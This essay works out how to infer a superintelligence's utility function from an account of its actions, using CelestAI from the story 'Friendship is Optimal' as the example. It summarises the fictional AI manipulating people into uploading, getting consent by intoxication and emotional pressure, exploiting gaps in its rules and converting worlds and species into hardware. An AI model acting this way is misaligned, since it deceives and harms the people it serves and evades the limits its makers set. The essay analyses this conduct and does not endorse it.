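# Inferring a superintelligence's utility function from an account of its actions

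## The problem and the story used as an example

Inferring an agent's utility function means working backwards from what the agent did to what it was trying to bring about. Economists do something similar when they estimate a household's preferences from its shopping. AI researchers use inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, which take demonstrations of a task, such as driving, and return a guess at the goal behind them. Researchers in both fields normally have many similar choices to compare and a fair idea of what the chooser knew.

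An observer of a superintelligence, meaning a machine that far outstrips people at nearly every kind of thinking, may be unable to inspect its code or run experiments on it, and may have only a narrative of what it did and said. The record consists of the acts, omissions, statements and outcomes that the narrative reports. The task is to say what the agent was maximising, precisely enough that a stranger could use the answer to predict a choice outside the record. "It wanted to help people" is too vague, because it leaves open whether the agent would rather help one person a great deal or ten people slightly. A candidate is an answer precise enough to test, consisting of one utility function and any constraints, proposed as an explanation of the record.

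A very capable agent makes fewer mistakes, so its results are closer to what it intended, which makes an account of its actions easier to interpret. But the account is also less trustworthy, because such an agent can foresee how people will interpret its behaviour and can do some things for show.

The running example is CelestAI, the superintelligence in "Friendship is Optimal", a 2012 story by a writer who publishes as iceman. Her maker builds her to run a My Little Pony online game, and by the end she is converting galaxies into computers to run it.

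### The vocabulary of goals

Six terms recur in work on what agents want, and an imaginary robot that tends a vegetable bed can illustrate all of them.

| Term | Meaning | The robot's case |
|---|---|---|
| Utility function | A rule that gives every outcome a number, such that the agent prefers outcomes, and gambles over them, with higher expected numbers | A summer of tomatoes gets 10, a summer of beans 4, a bare bed 0 |
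| Reward function | A rule that gives each step of a process a number; the agent maximises the sum, with later steps usually discounted | Each ripe tomato earns a point on the day of picking, and a point tomorrow counts for 0.99 of a point today |
| Policy | What the agent would do in every situation, including those that never arise | Water dry soil; cover the bed in a frost, even in a garden that never freezes |
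| Terminal goal | Something the agent wants for its own sake | Ripe tomatoes |
| Instrumental goal | Something the agent wants only because it helps to reach something else | A full water tank |
| Constraint | A rule that limits what the agent may do, whether or not the agent values what the rule protects | Stay off the neighbour's plot, even if the light is better there |

A reward function scores single steps, while a utility function scores whole histories. If the rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂, …, and γ is a discount factor a little below 1, then the total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … can serve as a utility function over histories. Converting a utility function into rewards is not always possible. Suppose the robot grows either beans or tomatoes in spring and again in autumn, and prefers a year with both crops, in either order, to a year with the same crop twice. No fixed number of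 points per crop reproduces this preference, because beans would have to earn more than tomatoes after a tomato crop and less after a bean crop. A reward function could express the preference only if the designer built a memory of the earlier crop into each step.

A policy includes what the robot would do in situations that no record of its actions covers. The robot in the frost-free garden would cover the bed if there were a frost, but nobody will ever see it do so. Ends and means can also look alike for a long time. A robot that fills its tank every morning for the sake of the tomatoes behaves, for a week or so, just like one that simply likes full tanks. Similarly, a robot with no interest in the neighbour's lettuces would stay out of the neighbour's garden even without a constraint, so staying out doesn't show that it has one.

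### What preferences can fix

Choices between certain outcomes show only the order of the robot's preferences. If the robot chooses tomatoes over beans, and beans over a bare bed, its utilities for the three could be 10, 4 and 0, but they could also be 10, 9 and 0, or 10, 1 and 0. Such choices can't distinguish these three utility functions, even though they would lead the robot to take very different risks.

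A gamble separates them. The robot can either have beans for certain or sow a variety of tomato that ripens with probability p and otherwise leaves the bed bare. The expected utility of sowing is p × 10 + (1 − p) × 0, or 10p. If the robot is indifferent between the two when p is 0.4, then beans are worth 4. If it were instead indifferent when p is 0.9, beans would be worth 9.

The values 10 and 0 were arbitrary. If the bare bed is assigned 20 and the tomatoes 70, the same indifference puts beans at 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 40, and every choice stays the same. On both scales, beans are four tenths of the way from the worst outcome to the best. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise have different zeros and degrees of different sizes, but the larger of two rises in temperature is the same on both.

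The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the general result in 1947. They asked four things of an agent's preferences over gambles:

- Completeness: faced with any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
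- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers.

An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some function u. Any other function v that represents the same preferences in this way has the form v = a·u + b, where a is positive. Preferences over all gambles therefore fix the utility function except for its zero point (b) and its unit (a).

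No behaviour could reveal those two numbers, but that is no loss to the observer, since they never affect a choice. They do mean that utilities inferred for two different agents have no common scale, so the observer cannot compare CelestAI's utilities with those of one of her players to tell which of them wants something more.

The theorem starts from preferences over all gambles, however, and a narrative shows only a few. If the robot refuses the tomato gamble at p = 0.3 and accepts it at p = 0.5, the observer can infer that the utility of beans is between 3 and 5, but can't narrow the range further. Even this inference requires knowing what odds the robot assigned. A robot that sows the difficult tomatoes may place little value on beans, or it may overestimate the chance that the tomatoes will grow.

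### What source code would add

An agent that satisfies the theorem's four conditions acts as if it had a utility function, but it can do so without storing a table of numbers anywhere. The utility function is then an observer's description of the agent's choices. Other agents do contain such a function, as a piece of program that scores outcomes and drives their actions. For these agents, source code could answer questions that behaviour leaves open.

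Suppose one line of the robot's program scores each plan by the number of ripe tomatoes, and another selects the plan with the highest score. Anyone who reads the program learns that the robot counts tomatoes and does not weigh them. Years of watching the robot might never have shown this if the most numerous crop was always also the heaviest. The reader would also find the constraint, a test that runs before any scoring and rejects every plan that crosses the neighbour's boundary. In the code, this test looks quite different from a large penalty inside the score, though the two may produce the same behaviour for as long as the robot runs.

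Even then, the reader would have to confirm that the scoring line governs the choice, because programs accumulate code that no longer does anything. A term in the score may also depend on another component. If the program counts tomatoes by calling an image classifier, the robot maximises the number of things the classifier labels as tomatoes, which might include painted stones. A reader of CelestAI's code would have to trace the word "human" to its definition for the same reason.

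Code helps much less when the designers trained the agent and never wrote out its goal. A large neural network's program mostly describes how to combine inputs with a vast set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. Whatever goal the network has is spread across those weights, and no line of code states it. The training code may well include an explicit reward function, but that function describes how the trainers scored the network, which can differ from the goal it learned. For example, a robot scored on gathering tomatoes could have earned full marks by learning to gather red things, if tomatoes were the only red things in the garden where it trained.

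Iceman drew this contrast himself in *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), eleven years after the story. The story assumed a seed AI, a program that improves itself by rewriting its own source code, with a utility function inside it. Iceman wrote that neither AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, nor GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, has a utility function in that sense. This is a blogger's opinion, and it depends on a narrow sense of the term, which iceman ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. AlphaGo's designers did train it on an explicit signal, whether it won or lost. Within the fiction, CelestAI's goal exists as something her programmer, Hanna, wrote down and could look up, though a player of the game could not.

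### "Friendship is Optimal"

According to the plot summary on TV Tropes, a wiki that catalogues the devices of fiction, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online My Little Pony game from Hofvarpnir Studios. Hanna, who runs the studio, is one of the world's leading experts on AI. Her previous game AI, Loki, showed signs of wanting to take over the world before the studio shut it down, and she wants to prevent an AI from destroying humanity. For the new game she makes CelestAI, who appears as the pony princess Celestia and whose only drive is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies".

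Hanna also forbids CelestAI to coerce anyone into uploading and requires her to get people's consent before she uploads them or alters their minds. CelestAI may tell Hofvarpnir's employees only what she believes to be true. She obeys the wording of these rules and exploits the gaps. For example, consent doesn't have to be informed, so when she wants the agreement of Lars, who has made money from the game, she gets him drunk to make him more willing.

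CelestAI invents uploading, which moves a human mind into the game as a pony and destroys the body. Many of the first people to upload are terminally ill. David, a lonely young man, uploads after she plays on his failures in dating, and Hanna uploads too. Meanwhile, CelestAI deletes copies of Hanna's research and destroys rival AIs, one of which was about to release a plague that would have forced every face into a smile. Society decays as people leave, and decades later the last human on Earth dies without uploading.

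CelestAI then turns the planet into computing hardware, killing all remaining life on it, and sends copies of herself to other galaxies to do the same. One six-limbed alien species fits her programmed definition of "human", and she persuades its members to upload. She uses species outside the definition as raw material. Those who upload live on inside the game for hundreds of millions of years, and few tire of it.

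Iceman released the story in instalments in November 2012 on Fimfiction, a site for My Little Pony fan fiction. Members of LessWrong, a forum devoted to rationality and AI, had helped edit it. According to TV Tropes, Iceman wrote it partly to draw attention to AI research and safety. Its portrayal of AI draws heavily on the Sequences, a long series of essays that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the LessWrong community.

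Readers disagree about what kind of ending the story has. Contributors to TV Tropes class the story as cosmic horror and add that some readers miss its warning because the game world looks like a utopia. Two readers can disagree about whether CelestAI's universe is a good one and still ascribe the same utility function to her.

The story is attractive for an exercise in inference because CelestAI's maker states the goal, though in a phrase that several different formulas would fit, and because the acts range from a chat with a single player to the dismantling of galaxies. Its weakness as a test case is that an author only has to define a character as far as the plot requires. If iceman never decided how CelestAI would trade one very satisfied pony against two moderately satisfied ones, there is no fact about that trade-off for an observer to find.

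The text is also short. *Ponyfeather Publishing Release* (2021), a small press's announcement of a printed anthology, describes it as a novella below the press's 50,000-word minimum. The press filled the volume with works by fifteen authors set in the same world. Other writers had iceman's permission to use the setting, and iceman supplied a preface. Much of what fans know about CelestAI may therefore come from stories that iceman did not write.

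## Collecting the evidence and grading it

Several writers have shaped what fans believe about CelestAI, so an observer has to note the source of each claim about her before relying on it. The same habit helps with a real agent, because an eyewitness, a log file and a press release may all describe one event but deserve different amounts of trust.

### Drawing up the record

The observer first lists the texts that will count as evidence, then reads them and makes one entry for each thing the agent did, said or failed to do. A usable entry gives the event, the person who reported it and how that person could have known about it.

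An entry should record the action without the motive, as in "CelestAI deleted Hanna's research." Adding "to protect humanity" would introduce a theory of CelestAI's goal, and an observer who starts with that theory will reach it again as the conclusion. If a character explains why CelestAI did it, the explanation gets its own entry under that character's name.

Readers' inferences also need their own entries. According to TV Tropes, Lars gets drunk on a single virtual beer at one of the centres where people upload, and there are hints that CelestAI injected alcohol into his blood. The record lists his drunkenness as an event and the injection as an inference. Most readers would accept the inference, since a virtual beer shouldn't make anyone drunk, but a candidate utility function may later depend on exactly what she did to him.

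Each entry then gets a reliability grade, which is high for an event the narrator describes directly, medium for a character's claim or a reader's inference, and low for anything that depends on a text outside the story. The grade measures how sure the observer can be that something happened in the story, not how much it reveals about the utility function. For example, CelestAI clearly runs the game every day, but almost any candidate utility function would lead her to do that.

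Evidence taken from a summary stays provisional until the observer checks it against the story, because summaries mix events with opinions. According to one TV Tropes entry, CelestAI's programming doesn't let her consider the consequences of uploading everyone. According to another, she understands human morality and claims that her conduct meets its standards. The observer can record her claim as a statement she made, but the rest is the contributors' interpretation.

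The table gives one CelestAI entry for each kind of evidence. The details come from TV Tropes, including its page on *Friendship Is Optimal: Always Say No*, a story by Defoloce set in iceman's world. The grades assume that the summaries are accurate.

| Kind of evidence | CelestAI entry | What it can show | How it can mislead | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | She persuades programmers who could build a rival AI to upload | What she puts effort into | One act can serve several goals; these uploads also bring her new players | High |
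| Omission | She lets the last human die without uploading him | A limit on what she will do | She may have had no way to do it | High |
| Cost accepted | She leaves Lars unhappy for his first month as a pony | What she ranks above his comfort | A cost to him may not be a cost to her | Medium |
| Agent's statement | She tells Lars that steering people towards uploading isn't coercion, as her programming defines it | How she applies a rule | She may choose her words for their effect | Medium |
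| Maker's statement | Hanna gives the goal as satisfying values "through friendship and ponies" | What Hanna meant to build | The program may do something else | Medium |
| Narrator's statement | That she might hack physics with ordinary hardware "wasn't worth considering" | Facts about the fictional world | The opinion may be a character's | Medium |
| Author's remark | She values the ponies she creates as much as humans | What iceman had in mind | He may have decided it afterwards | Low |
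| Another writer's story | Defoloce's CelestAI says that "intent and consent need not be congruent" | How a well-informed reader interprets her rules | The idea may be Defoloce's alone | Low |

An omission is evidence about a goal only if the agent knew of the alternative and could have chosen it. CelestAI didn't persuade the last human to upload before he died, but TV Tropes describes persuading him as about the only thing she is unable to do, so this omission reveals little about what she wants. She also didn't upload him by force, though she presumably had the physical means, so that omission is better evidence of a limit on her conduct.

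An observer can learn more about an agent's utility function from acts that require it to give something up than from easy ones. After an unpleasant first month in the game, Lars learns that CelestAI could have altered his mind so that he enjoyed being a pony, and that he would have refused if she had offered this at the start. He asks why she didn't arrange things so that he would want the change. She stares at him until he realises that she has. An agent that cared only about Lars's satisfaction at each moment, with no rule about consent, would have altered him on the first day. CelestAI may therefore have accepted the unpleasant month to get his consent. But the observer has to check that the agent itself values what was lost. CelestAI's destruction of all the animals on Earth is a sacrifice for her only if her utility function gives animals weight, though many readers see it as a terrible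 one.

Her statements are reliable evidence of what she said, but not always of what she believes. She tells David that most women at college chase a small group of "bad boys", and TV Tropes notes that the story takes no position on whether this is true. The observer can record that she expected the claim to work on David without recording that she believes it. She must say only what she believes when speaking to Hofvarpnir's employees, but she has reasons to mislead everyone else, and these affect how much her words can reveal about her goal.

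Hanna wrote the rules, so her account is good evidence of their wording, but it is weaker evidence of their consequences. For example, her definition of a human includes a six-limbed alien species, which few people would call human. TV Tropes also mentions hints that Hanna foresaw most of what would happen and chose it as the best outcome available before someone built a worse AI. If she did, we can't infer from her silence about the consequences that she failed to see them.

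A narrator normally deserves more trust than any character, but some narration reports a character's opinion without saying so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) describes this technique, free indirect discourse, in which third-person narration carries a character's own view. In a passage that TV Tropes quotes, Hanna daydreams that CelestAI will discover a law of physics and immediately become omnipotent. Then she scolds herself, and the narration dismisses the idea as not worth considering. That dismissal is probably Hanna's own estimate of what CelestAI can do, although it reads like a fact.

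### The author as a second layer of inference

An observer infers a real agent's goal from its actions. CelestAI is fictional, so her actions show either what iceman thought an agent with her goal would do or what he needed her to do for the plot. The observer has to consider both possibilities before drawing a conclusion about her goal.

Iceman has admitted one slip of this kind. Commenting on *Caelum Est Conterrens*, a story by Chatoyance, who also writes in his setting, he accepted the criticism that his CelestAI talks to different characters in the same way, when of course she would adapt to each of them. An observer might have wrongly inferred from her uniform manner that she cares little about individual players, when it came from how iceman wrote the dialogue.

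Lars is a harder case. After uploading, he spends most of his time drinking and having sex. In a 2014 discussion on LessWrong, one reader objected that CelestAI does nothing to help him develop beyond this life. The reader said that nothing in her rules explains this limit, and that it is "just how the story plays out". Another participant replied that a person could prefer to live exactly as Lars does and also prefer to keep that preference, in which case satisfying that person's values would mean leaving him alone.

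CelestAI's omission is evidence that she serves the values people already have and ignores those they might acquire, but only if the reply is right. If the objection is right, the omission reflects iceman's choices as a writer. TV Tropes describes Lars's purpose in the story as showing how CelestAI could manipulate an average person who cares about wealth and status into uploading. Once he is a contented pony, his development no longer matters to the plot. Since the omission fits both explanations, it is weak evidence for either.

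One way to grade an episode as evidence is to ask whether the plot would still work without it. The plot depends on CelestAI winning people over, so her success at persuading them is weak evidence of how iceman imagined her priorities. It doesn't depend on her making ponies vegetarian and then giving plants that taste like meat to those who enjoy it, so that detail is better evidence. There, she keeps a feature of the pony world and changes the food instead of people's tastes.

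Audiences can also influence what characters do. In *My Recent Polish MLP Magazine Interview!*, Chatoyance (2016) regretted two chapters of a novel of hers set in a different fictional world. She had punished one character severely because her fans wanted it, against her own sense of the story. A reader who tried to infer the characters' values from those chapters would learn what the fans wanted instead.

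The need for drama affects which events a story includes. Chatoyance observed that most stories in the Optimalverse, as fans call iceman's setting, end soon after a character uploads, because a contented life contains no conflict. The stories therefore have many scenes in which CelestAI persuades someone to upload and few from the centuries of life in the game that follow. An observer who counted scenes might conclude that she cares about uploading for its own sake. Her choices during those centuries would also be the best evidence of what she counts as satisfying someone's values.

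### What is true in a story

Readers accept many things about a story that its author never wrote down. Arthur Conan Doyle never mentions Sherlock Holmes's liver, but they assume Holmes has one. In *Truth in Fiction* (1978), the philosopher David Lewis tried to explain which unstated claims are true in a fiction. He started from the idea that a storyteller pretends to report known facts, and asked what else would be true if the report were genuine.

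His answer uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. García-Carpintero, in *Truth in Fiction Reprised*, sets out three versions and notes that Lewis did not commit himself to any one of them:

- Analysis 0: a claim is true in a story if it holds in every possible world where someone tells the story as known fact.
- Analysis 1: a claim is true in a story if some world where someone tells the story as known fact, and the claim holds, differs less from our world than any world where someone tells it as known fact and the claim fails.
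- Analysis 2: this makes the same comparison, but measures the differences from worlds in which all the overt beliefs of the author's community are true. The claim has to win the comparison from every one of these worlds. A belief is overt if nearly all members of the community hold it, nearly all of them think that the others hold it too, and the same is true at each further level of beliefs about beliefs.

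Analysis 0 allows very little beyond what the author stated. Analysis 1 fills the gaps with real facts, and Analysis 2 with what the author's community took for granted.

In Doyle's "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", whether Holmes solved the case depends on the choice of analysis. Holmes concludes that a snake reached its victim by a bell-rope. Many readers identify the snake as a Russell's viper, which can't climb a rope (Futility Closet, *Truth in Fiction*, 2014). Under Analysis 1, Holmes therefore got the case wrong. Lewis pointed out that Doyle never quite states that Holmes was right, which leaves this reading open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects it, on the ground that Doyle's ignorance of zoology shouldn't turn Holmes into a bungler. Under Analysis 2, Holmes was right, because Doyle's readers trusted him and believed that such snakes could climb.

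CelestAI's plans raise the same difficulty. By the end of the story she intends to harvest all the matter in the universe. Astronomers think the expansion of space has already put most visible galaxies out of reach, even for a probe at the speed of light. Under Analysis 1, either she has blundered or "all the matter" loosely means all the matter she can reach. Under Analysis 2, whether the plan can succeed depends on what iceman's readers openly took for granted in 2012. If they had no common view, the story leaves the question open, and the observer shouldn't count the plan as a mistake.

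Both analyses have awkward results. Under Analysis 1, if Napoleon had 100,001 hairs at the battle of Austerlitz, he also did in the Holmes stories. Under Analysis 2, God exists in any Victorian novel that never raises the subject, because Victorian England was openly religious. Analysis 2 also requires the reader to identify the author's community, and iceman has two plausible ones, LessWrong and Fimfiction. If one group took it for granted that an uploaded mind is the same person and the other didn't, whether CelestAI rescues people or kills them could depend on which community the reader chose.

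Some questions have no answer whichever analysis a reader prefers. It is true in the stories that Holmes has a liver, but not that his liver is any particular size. Similarly, suppose that nothing in iceman's story favours a CelestAI who maximises total satisfaction over one who maximises the average, or vice versa. If worlds containing one are no closer than worlds containing the other, neither description is true in the story. It may still be true in the story that she has some rule for such cases, just as it is true that Holmes's liver has some size.

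When the story leaves open which description fits CelestAI, the accurate entry is "the story does not settle this". Giving each description a 50 per cent chance would treat the gap in the story as an unknown fact. The same estimate could be sensible for a real agent, because the agent would do something if it faced the choice, even if nobody ever found out what.

### Which texts count

A remark from iceman might seem to fill such a blank, and some of his remarks would change the goal considerably. According to TV Tropes, he said that CelestAI values created ponies as much as humans. If so, she can increase the total of satisfied values by creating ponies as well as by uploading people. Small differences in wording matter too. In an announcement on LessWrong, iceman described an optimizer written to satisfy "human values", while the summary on TV Tropes has "everybody's values". "Everybody"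 might include a being that Hanna's definition of "human" excludes.

Philosophers and critics disagree about how much authority an author has here. Intentionalists hold that a work's meaning depends on what its author intended, which makes iceman's remarks relevant testimony. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation* points out that even intentionalists accept the work itself as the best evidence of the intention. Later remarks are weaker evidence, because the author may be settling a question he never considered while writing. Opponents of intentionalism hold that readers should judge by the text. For them, anyone who thinks created ponies count equally has to find support in the story, and iceman's opinion is one more interpretation.

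Authors can change what is true in their fiction by publishing more of it. Aesthetics for Birds, a blog on the philosophy of art, gives the example of Holmes's death. Doyle meant to kill Holmes for good, and for years afterwards a reader who said "Holmes is dead" was right about the stories published so far. But Doyle's intention didn't limit what he could write later, and in 1903 he published a story in which Holmes turned out to be alive, which made the reader's claim false.

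The status of *The Rules of the Optimalverse* therefore matters. TV Tropes lists it as a companion text that fills in several blanks. It supplies facts about CelestAI if readers treat it as further storytelling, but if they treat it as guidance for people writing in the setting, it supplies only assumptions those writers can share and leaves the blanks in the original story unfilled.

Iceman leaves room for readers to disagree with him. In the comment on *Caelum Est Conterrens*, he had no objection to a CelestAI with a different voice, provided that she "follows her programming to its logical conclusion". He thus ranks her programming above his portrayal of her, and anyone can reason about where the programming leads. Chatoyance went further in her interview, writing that iceman "perhaps failed to fully understand" his own premise, because he had set out to write horror and had described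 something like heaven. She disagrees with him about whether the outcome is good, but a reader who also thinks he misunderstood his premise could reject his remark about created ponies.

Other writers' stories need similar care. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, compared readers to people who pretend to learn history from several storytellers and combine what they hear. Scrulch the dragon can breathe fire in his own tale even if it hardly mentions fire, because readers have learned about dragons elsewhere. By this argument, fan stories and the original cartoon could fill in parts of CelestAI's character. Using the cartoon would be risky, though, because CelestAI reminds people that she looks like a pony but doesn't think like one.

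Sources are harder to combine when they conflict. In Defoloce's *Always Say No*, CelestAI lets an explosion maim Greg, a former soldier who works for her, so that he must choose between uploading and bleeding to death. Iceman's CelestAI is not allowed to coerce anyone into uploading. Defoloce may have found a gap in her definition of coercion or written an agent with a looser rule.

Lewis suggested dividing an inconsistent fiction into consistent fragments. A cautious reader accepts only what is true in every fragment. A more generous reader accepts whatever is true in at least one, but doesn't combine claims from different fragments. For example, Doyle gives Dr Watson a shoulder wound in one story and a leg wound in another. The generous reader accepts each claim but denies that Watson had both wounds. Similarly, a utility function has to explain one consistent version of CelestAI. A candidate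 that takes its goal from iceman's story and its constraints from Defoloce's may describe an agent that neither writer imagined.

The observer should keep three versions of the record: one from iceman's story alone, one that adds his remarks and the *Rules*, and one that also adds other writers' stories. If a conclusion about CelestAI's goal holds in all three, the observer doesn't need to settle which texts count. When a conclusion holds only in the largest version, the observer should report that it depends on including the other writers' stories. Agreement among ten fan stories is weaker evidence than it may appear, because their authors all started from the same original.

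### Histories and incident reports

Historians and accident investigators also work from incomplete accounts, but their gaps have different causes. Witnesses forget or die, software overwrites its logs, and whoever writes the report leaves out what seems unimportant. A superintelligence might also have destroyed some of the evidence. In all these cases the missing facts existed, and a letter or a backup copy may yet turn up, whereas there is no log to find of a choice that iceman didn't imagine.

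An observer of a real agent should ask how each gap in the record arose. If an operator keeps logs only from days when something went wrong, the record will exaggerate how often the agent causes trouble. If the operator keeps only the logs of completed tasks, the record will omit the tasks the agent abandoned, and with them the evidence of which downsides it refused to accept. An observer who knows how the logs were selected can correct for the selection, at least roughly.

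Factual accounts can also contain invention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the Roman historian Tacitus, who put made-up battle scenes into his *Histories*, and Janet Cooke, who invented much of "Jimmy's World", a 1980 *Washington Post* article that won her a Pulitzer Prize, which she later returned. Readers of such accounts have to allow for the author's imagination, as readers of iceman do, but they can look for another witness to the same events.

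## Turning a stated goal into formulas that can be tested

A candidate utility function can be tested against the record only if it makes a definite prediction. Hanna wrote down CelestAI's goal, which iceman gives in his LessWrong announcement as "satisfy human values through friendship and ponies". Two programmers could follow that phrase faithfully and still build machines that treat people very differently, because "satisfy", "values", "human" and "through" each leave a choice open. The observer has to make those choices before testing the goal against the record.

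### "Satisfy"

Suppose CelestAI has enough computing power to run either ten ponies whose satisfaction is 0.8 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, or twenty ponies at 0.7. If she maximises total satisfaction, she will run twenty, because 20 × 0.7 is 14 and 10 × 0.8 is 8. If she maximises average satisfaction, she will run ten. Hanna could also have told her to maximise the number of ponies above some satisfaction threshold. She would then run ten if the threshold were 0.75 and twenty if it were 0.6.

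CelestAI creates many new ponies, but this doesn't show whether she maximises total or average satisfaction. TV Tropes describes the ponies she designs as perfectly happy with their lives, and a perfectly happy newcomer normally raises both. Creating a pony who would be less satisfied than average would be more revealing, since it would raise the total and lower the average.

There is some evidence against a threshold. According to TV Tropes, she aims for the theoretical maximum of each individual's satisfaction. She also sends out probes to harvest other galaxies even though she already has enough resources to run Equestria, the game world, adequately. An agent that only needed to reach a threshold would have less reason to do this, although it might still want a reserve.

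Totals and averages both require a common scale for different people's satisfaction. Choices alone don't supply one, so Hanna's program must contain some rule for converting one person's satisfaction into another's. An observer can't assume that the "bits" CelestAI awards to ponies are proportional to their satisfaction. David compares two of his awards and wonders whether an epiphany really made him four times happier than a particularly good round of sex, but according to TV Tropes, bits serve only for bragging rights and for steering people who like to see a number go up.

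"Satisfy" can also mean either making a wish come true or making a person feel that it has. TV Tropes' *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal*, a page of readers' afterthoughts, notes that one of Hanna's strongest values at the end is not having "screwed up royally", and that CelestAI can handle this. Hanna made her decisions long ago, so if they were a terrible mistake, CelestAI can't undo them, but she can change what Hanna believes about them or how much she minds.

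David's companion Butterscotch, however, seems to be evidence that CelestAI cares about more than feelings. While David plays from home, CelestAI operates her as a character, and when he uploads, CelestAI gives her a neural network of her own. A good imitation would probably have satisfied David just as well, so CelestAI may have cared whether his companion really had a mind. But if created ponies count as people, giving Butterscotch a mind also added someone to satisfy, so an agent interested only in feelings would have had a reason to do the same.

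CelestAI also lets some uploaded people die, if they ask to and she is convinced this would satisfy their values. If felt satisfaction can't be negative, a death can't raise the total unless it frees computing power for somebody else. Her decision to allow these deaths is easier to explain if her goal is to fulfill wishes.

### "Values"

When CelestAI refers to a person's "values", she doesn't mean their moral principles. According to TV Tropes, iceman himself gave the example of a serial killer, for whom she would design ponies to be the victims.

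That still leaves at least four readings. Rachel, a young girl whose mother abuses her, runs away to an upload centre and becomes a filly called Almond Tart. Hanna could have told CelestAI to serve Rachel's present wishes, which on that day are probably to be safe and to stay away from home. She could have told it to serve Rachel's considered wishes, the ones Rachel would have if she knew more and had time to think, which might include seeing her mother again. She could have told it to serve whatever Rachel wants at each later time, including anything Rachel comes to want by agreeing to changes in her mind. Or she could have told it to give Rachel as much pleasure as possible, regardless of her wishes.

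These readings lead to different treatment over a long life. TV Tropes suggests that few uploaded people tire of the game partly because they can have CelestAI remove their boredom. If she serves the wishes they arrived with, and those include variety, she has to keep finding them new things to do. If she serves the wishes they have after changes they agreed to, she can remove the wish for variety and let them repeat the same happy week.

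CelestAI can also make people more intelligent, but she does so only when it would satisfy the values they already have. An agent that satisfies people's considered wishes might do this more widely, since more intelligent people could better work out what they want. This is only weak evidence that CelestAI is not such an agent, because she may be able to work out what people want without changing them.

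The 2014 LessWrong discussion about Lars got stuck on a similar ambiguity in the word "preference". The critic, who thought CelestAI should have helped Lars develop, argued that she changes people's preferences all the time by choosing which facts to tell them, how to tell them, and what circumstances to put them in. The other participant, who defended leaving Lars as he was, answered that this changes only people's plans. Someone who learns a new fact may act differently while still wanting the same things.

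The defender then suspected they were using the word differently and asked for definitions. The critic defined values as basic drives, such as those for food, sex, power, sleep and stimulation, and preferences as particular ways of meeting them, such as drinking hot chocolate before bed. By these definitions, CelestAI changes a preference whenever she persuades someone to meet a need in a new way. But the defender meant deeper commitments, such as Gandhi's preference not to murder, which a new fact can leave unchanged.

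They never agreed on a single meaning. The defender instead tried to separate acceptable from unacceptable ways of changing someone. The defender accepted telling a person new facts, offering moral arguments and pointing out conflicts among their preferences, but not humming a tune that overwrites a preference by exploiting a quirk of the brain. The defender admitted that this distinction was moral and didn't mark any natural boundary.

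The critic replied that nobody could define the forbidden methods precisely enough to stop a superintelligence. People's preferences are never fully consistent, and a superintelligence could use each inconsistency to move a person one small step. After enough steps, ordinary persuasion might produce the same result as the tune. The defender thought a person could have preferences consistent enough to resist this, but the critic doubted that anyone could be that consistent and still recognisably human.

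The observer must choose a definition of a wish, but doesn't have to decide who was right. In the candidates below, a wish is a terminal goal, something a person wants for its own sake. David wants company. If he would happily leave Earth once he learned he could find company in the game, then staying on Earth was never one of his wishes in this sense, and CelestAI changed only his plan. The critic's argument still matters over longer periods, because years of persuasion could change a person's terminal goals.

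### "Human"

Hanna can't have defined a human as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, because her definition covers the six-limbed aliens whom CelestAI persuades to upload. It also leaves out the other intelligent species that CelestAI uses as raw material.

These acts reveal part of the word's extension, the set of things it applies to. The observer can list possible definitions and check each one against the beings CelestAI has met.

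| Definition of "human" | People on Earth | Six-limbed species | Other intelligent species | Earth's animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A member of *Homo sapiens* | Yes | No | No | No |
| Any intelligent being | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anything that can enjoy or suffer | Yes | Yes | Probably | Many of them |
| A being whose brain has a structure like ours | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| What CelestAI does | Persuades them to upload | Persuades them to upload | Uses them as matter | Uses them as matter |

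Only the definition based on brain structure matches all four columns, and TV Tropes suggests it as the one CelestAI seems to use. But it needs refining, because a chimpanzee's brain is physically very similar to a human's, and she destroys every animal on Earth. The aliens evolved separately, so any likeness probably lies in how their brains process information. A definition based on a capacity for friendship might fit the same cases, if the excluded species lacked that capacity. With only one alien species on the list of humans, the observer can't tell which feature qualified it.

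CelestAI continues to satisfy the values of uploaded people, who no longer have brains, only programs that do the same work. Her definition must therefore include either simulated brains or anyone who met it before uploading. If iceman is right that created ponies count equally, simulated brains must be enough, because those ponies never had any other kind.

CelestAI also asks the six-limbed aliens to agree before she uploads them. This suggests that the rule requiring consent uses the same definition of "human" as the goal. A candidate formula with the wrong definition of "human" could predict everything CelestAI does on Earth and still be wrong about whether she would befriend or dismantle the inhabitants of the next galaxy.

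### "Through friendship and ponies"

Living alone as a human gardener might satisfy a man's values to degree 0.9, while living as a pony with friends would satisfy them to degree 0.6. The meaning of "through" determines which life CelestAI would give him.

If the pony clause is a constraint, the garden isn't available, and he becomes a pony. If friendship and ponies are part of the goal, CelestAI might score each life as his satisfaction plus k times the amount of friendship and ponies in it. If the pony life contains one unit of these and the garden contains none, the pony life scores 0.6 + k and the garden scores 0.9, so she makes him a pony whenever k is greater than 0.3. If ponies are only her preferred method, she uses them only when they satisfy him at least as well as the alternatives, so he gets his garden.

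A post on the Eldraeverse forum contrasts CelestAI with the Transcend, a superintelligence from another science-fiction setting, the Eldraeverse. Ponies would be optional for the Transcend, which would gladly satisfy someone's values with friendship and ponies if they were part of that person's "optimal solution-set".

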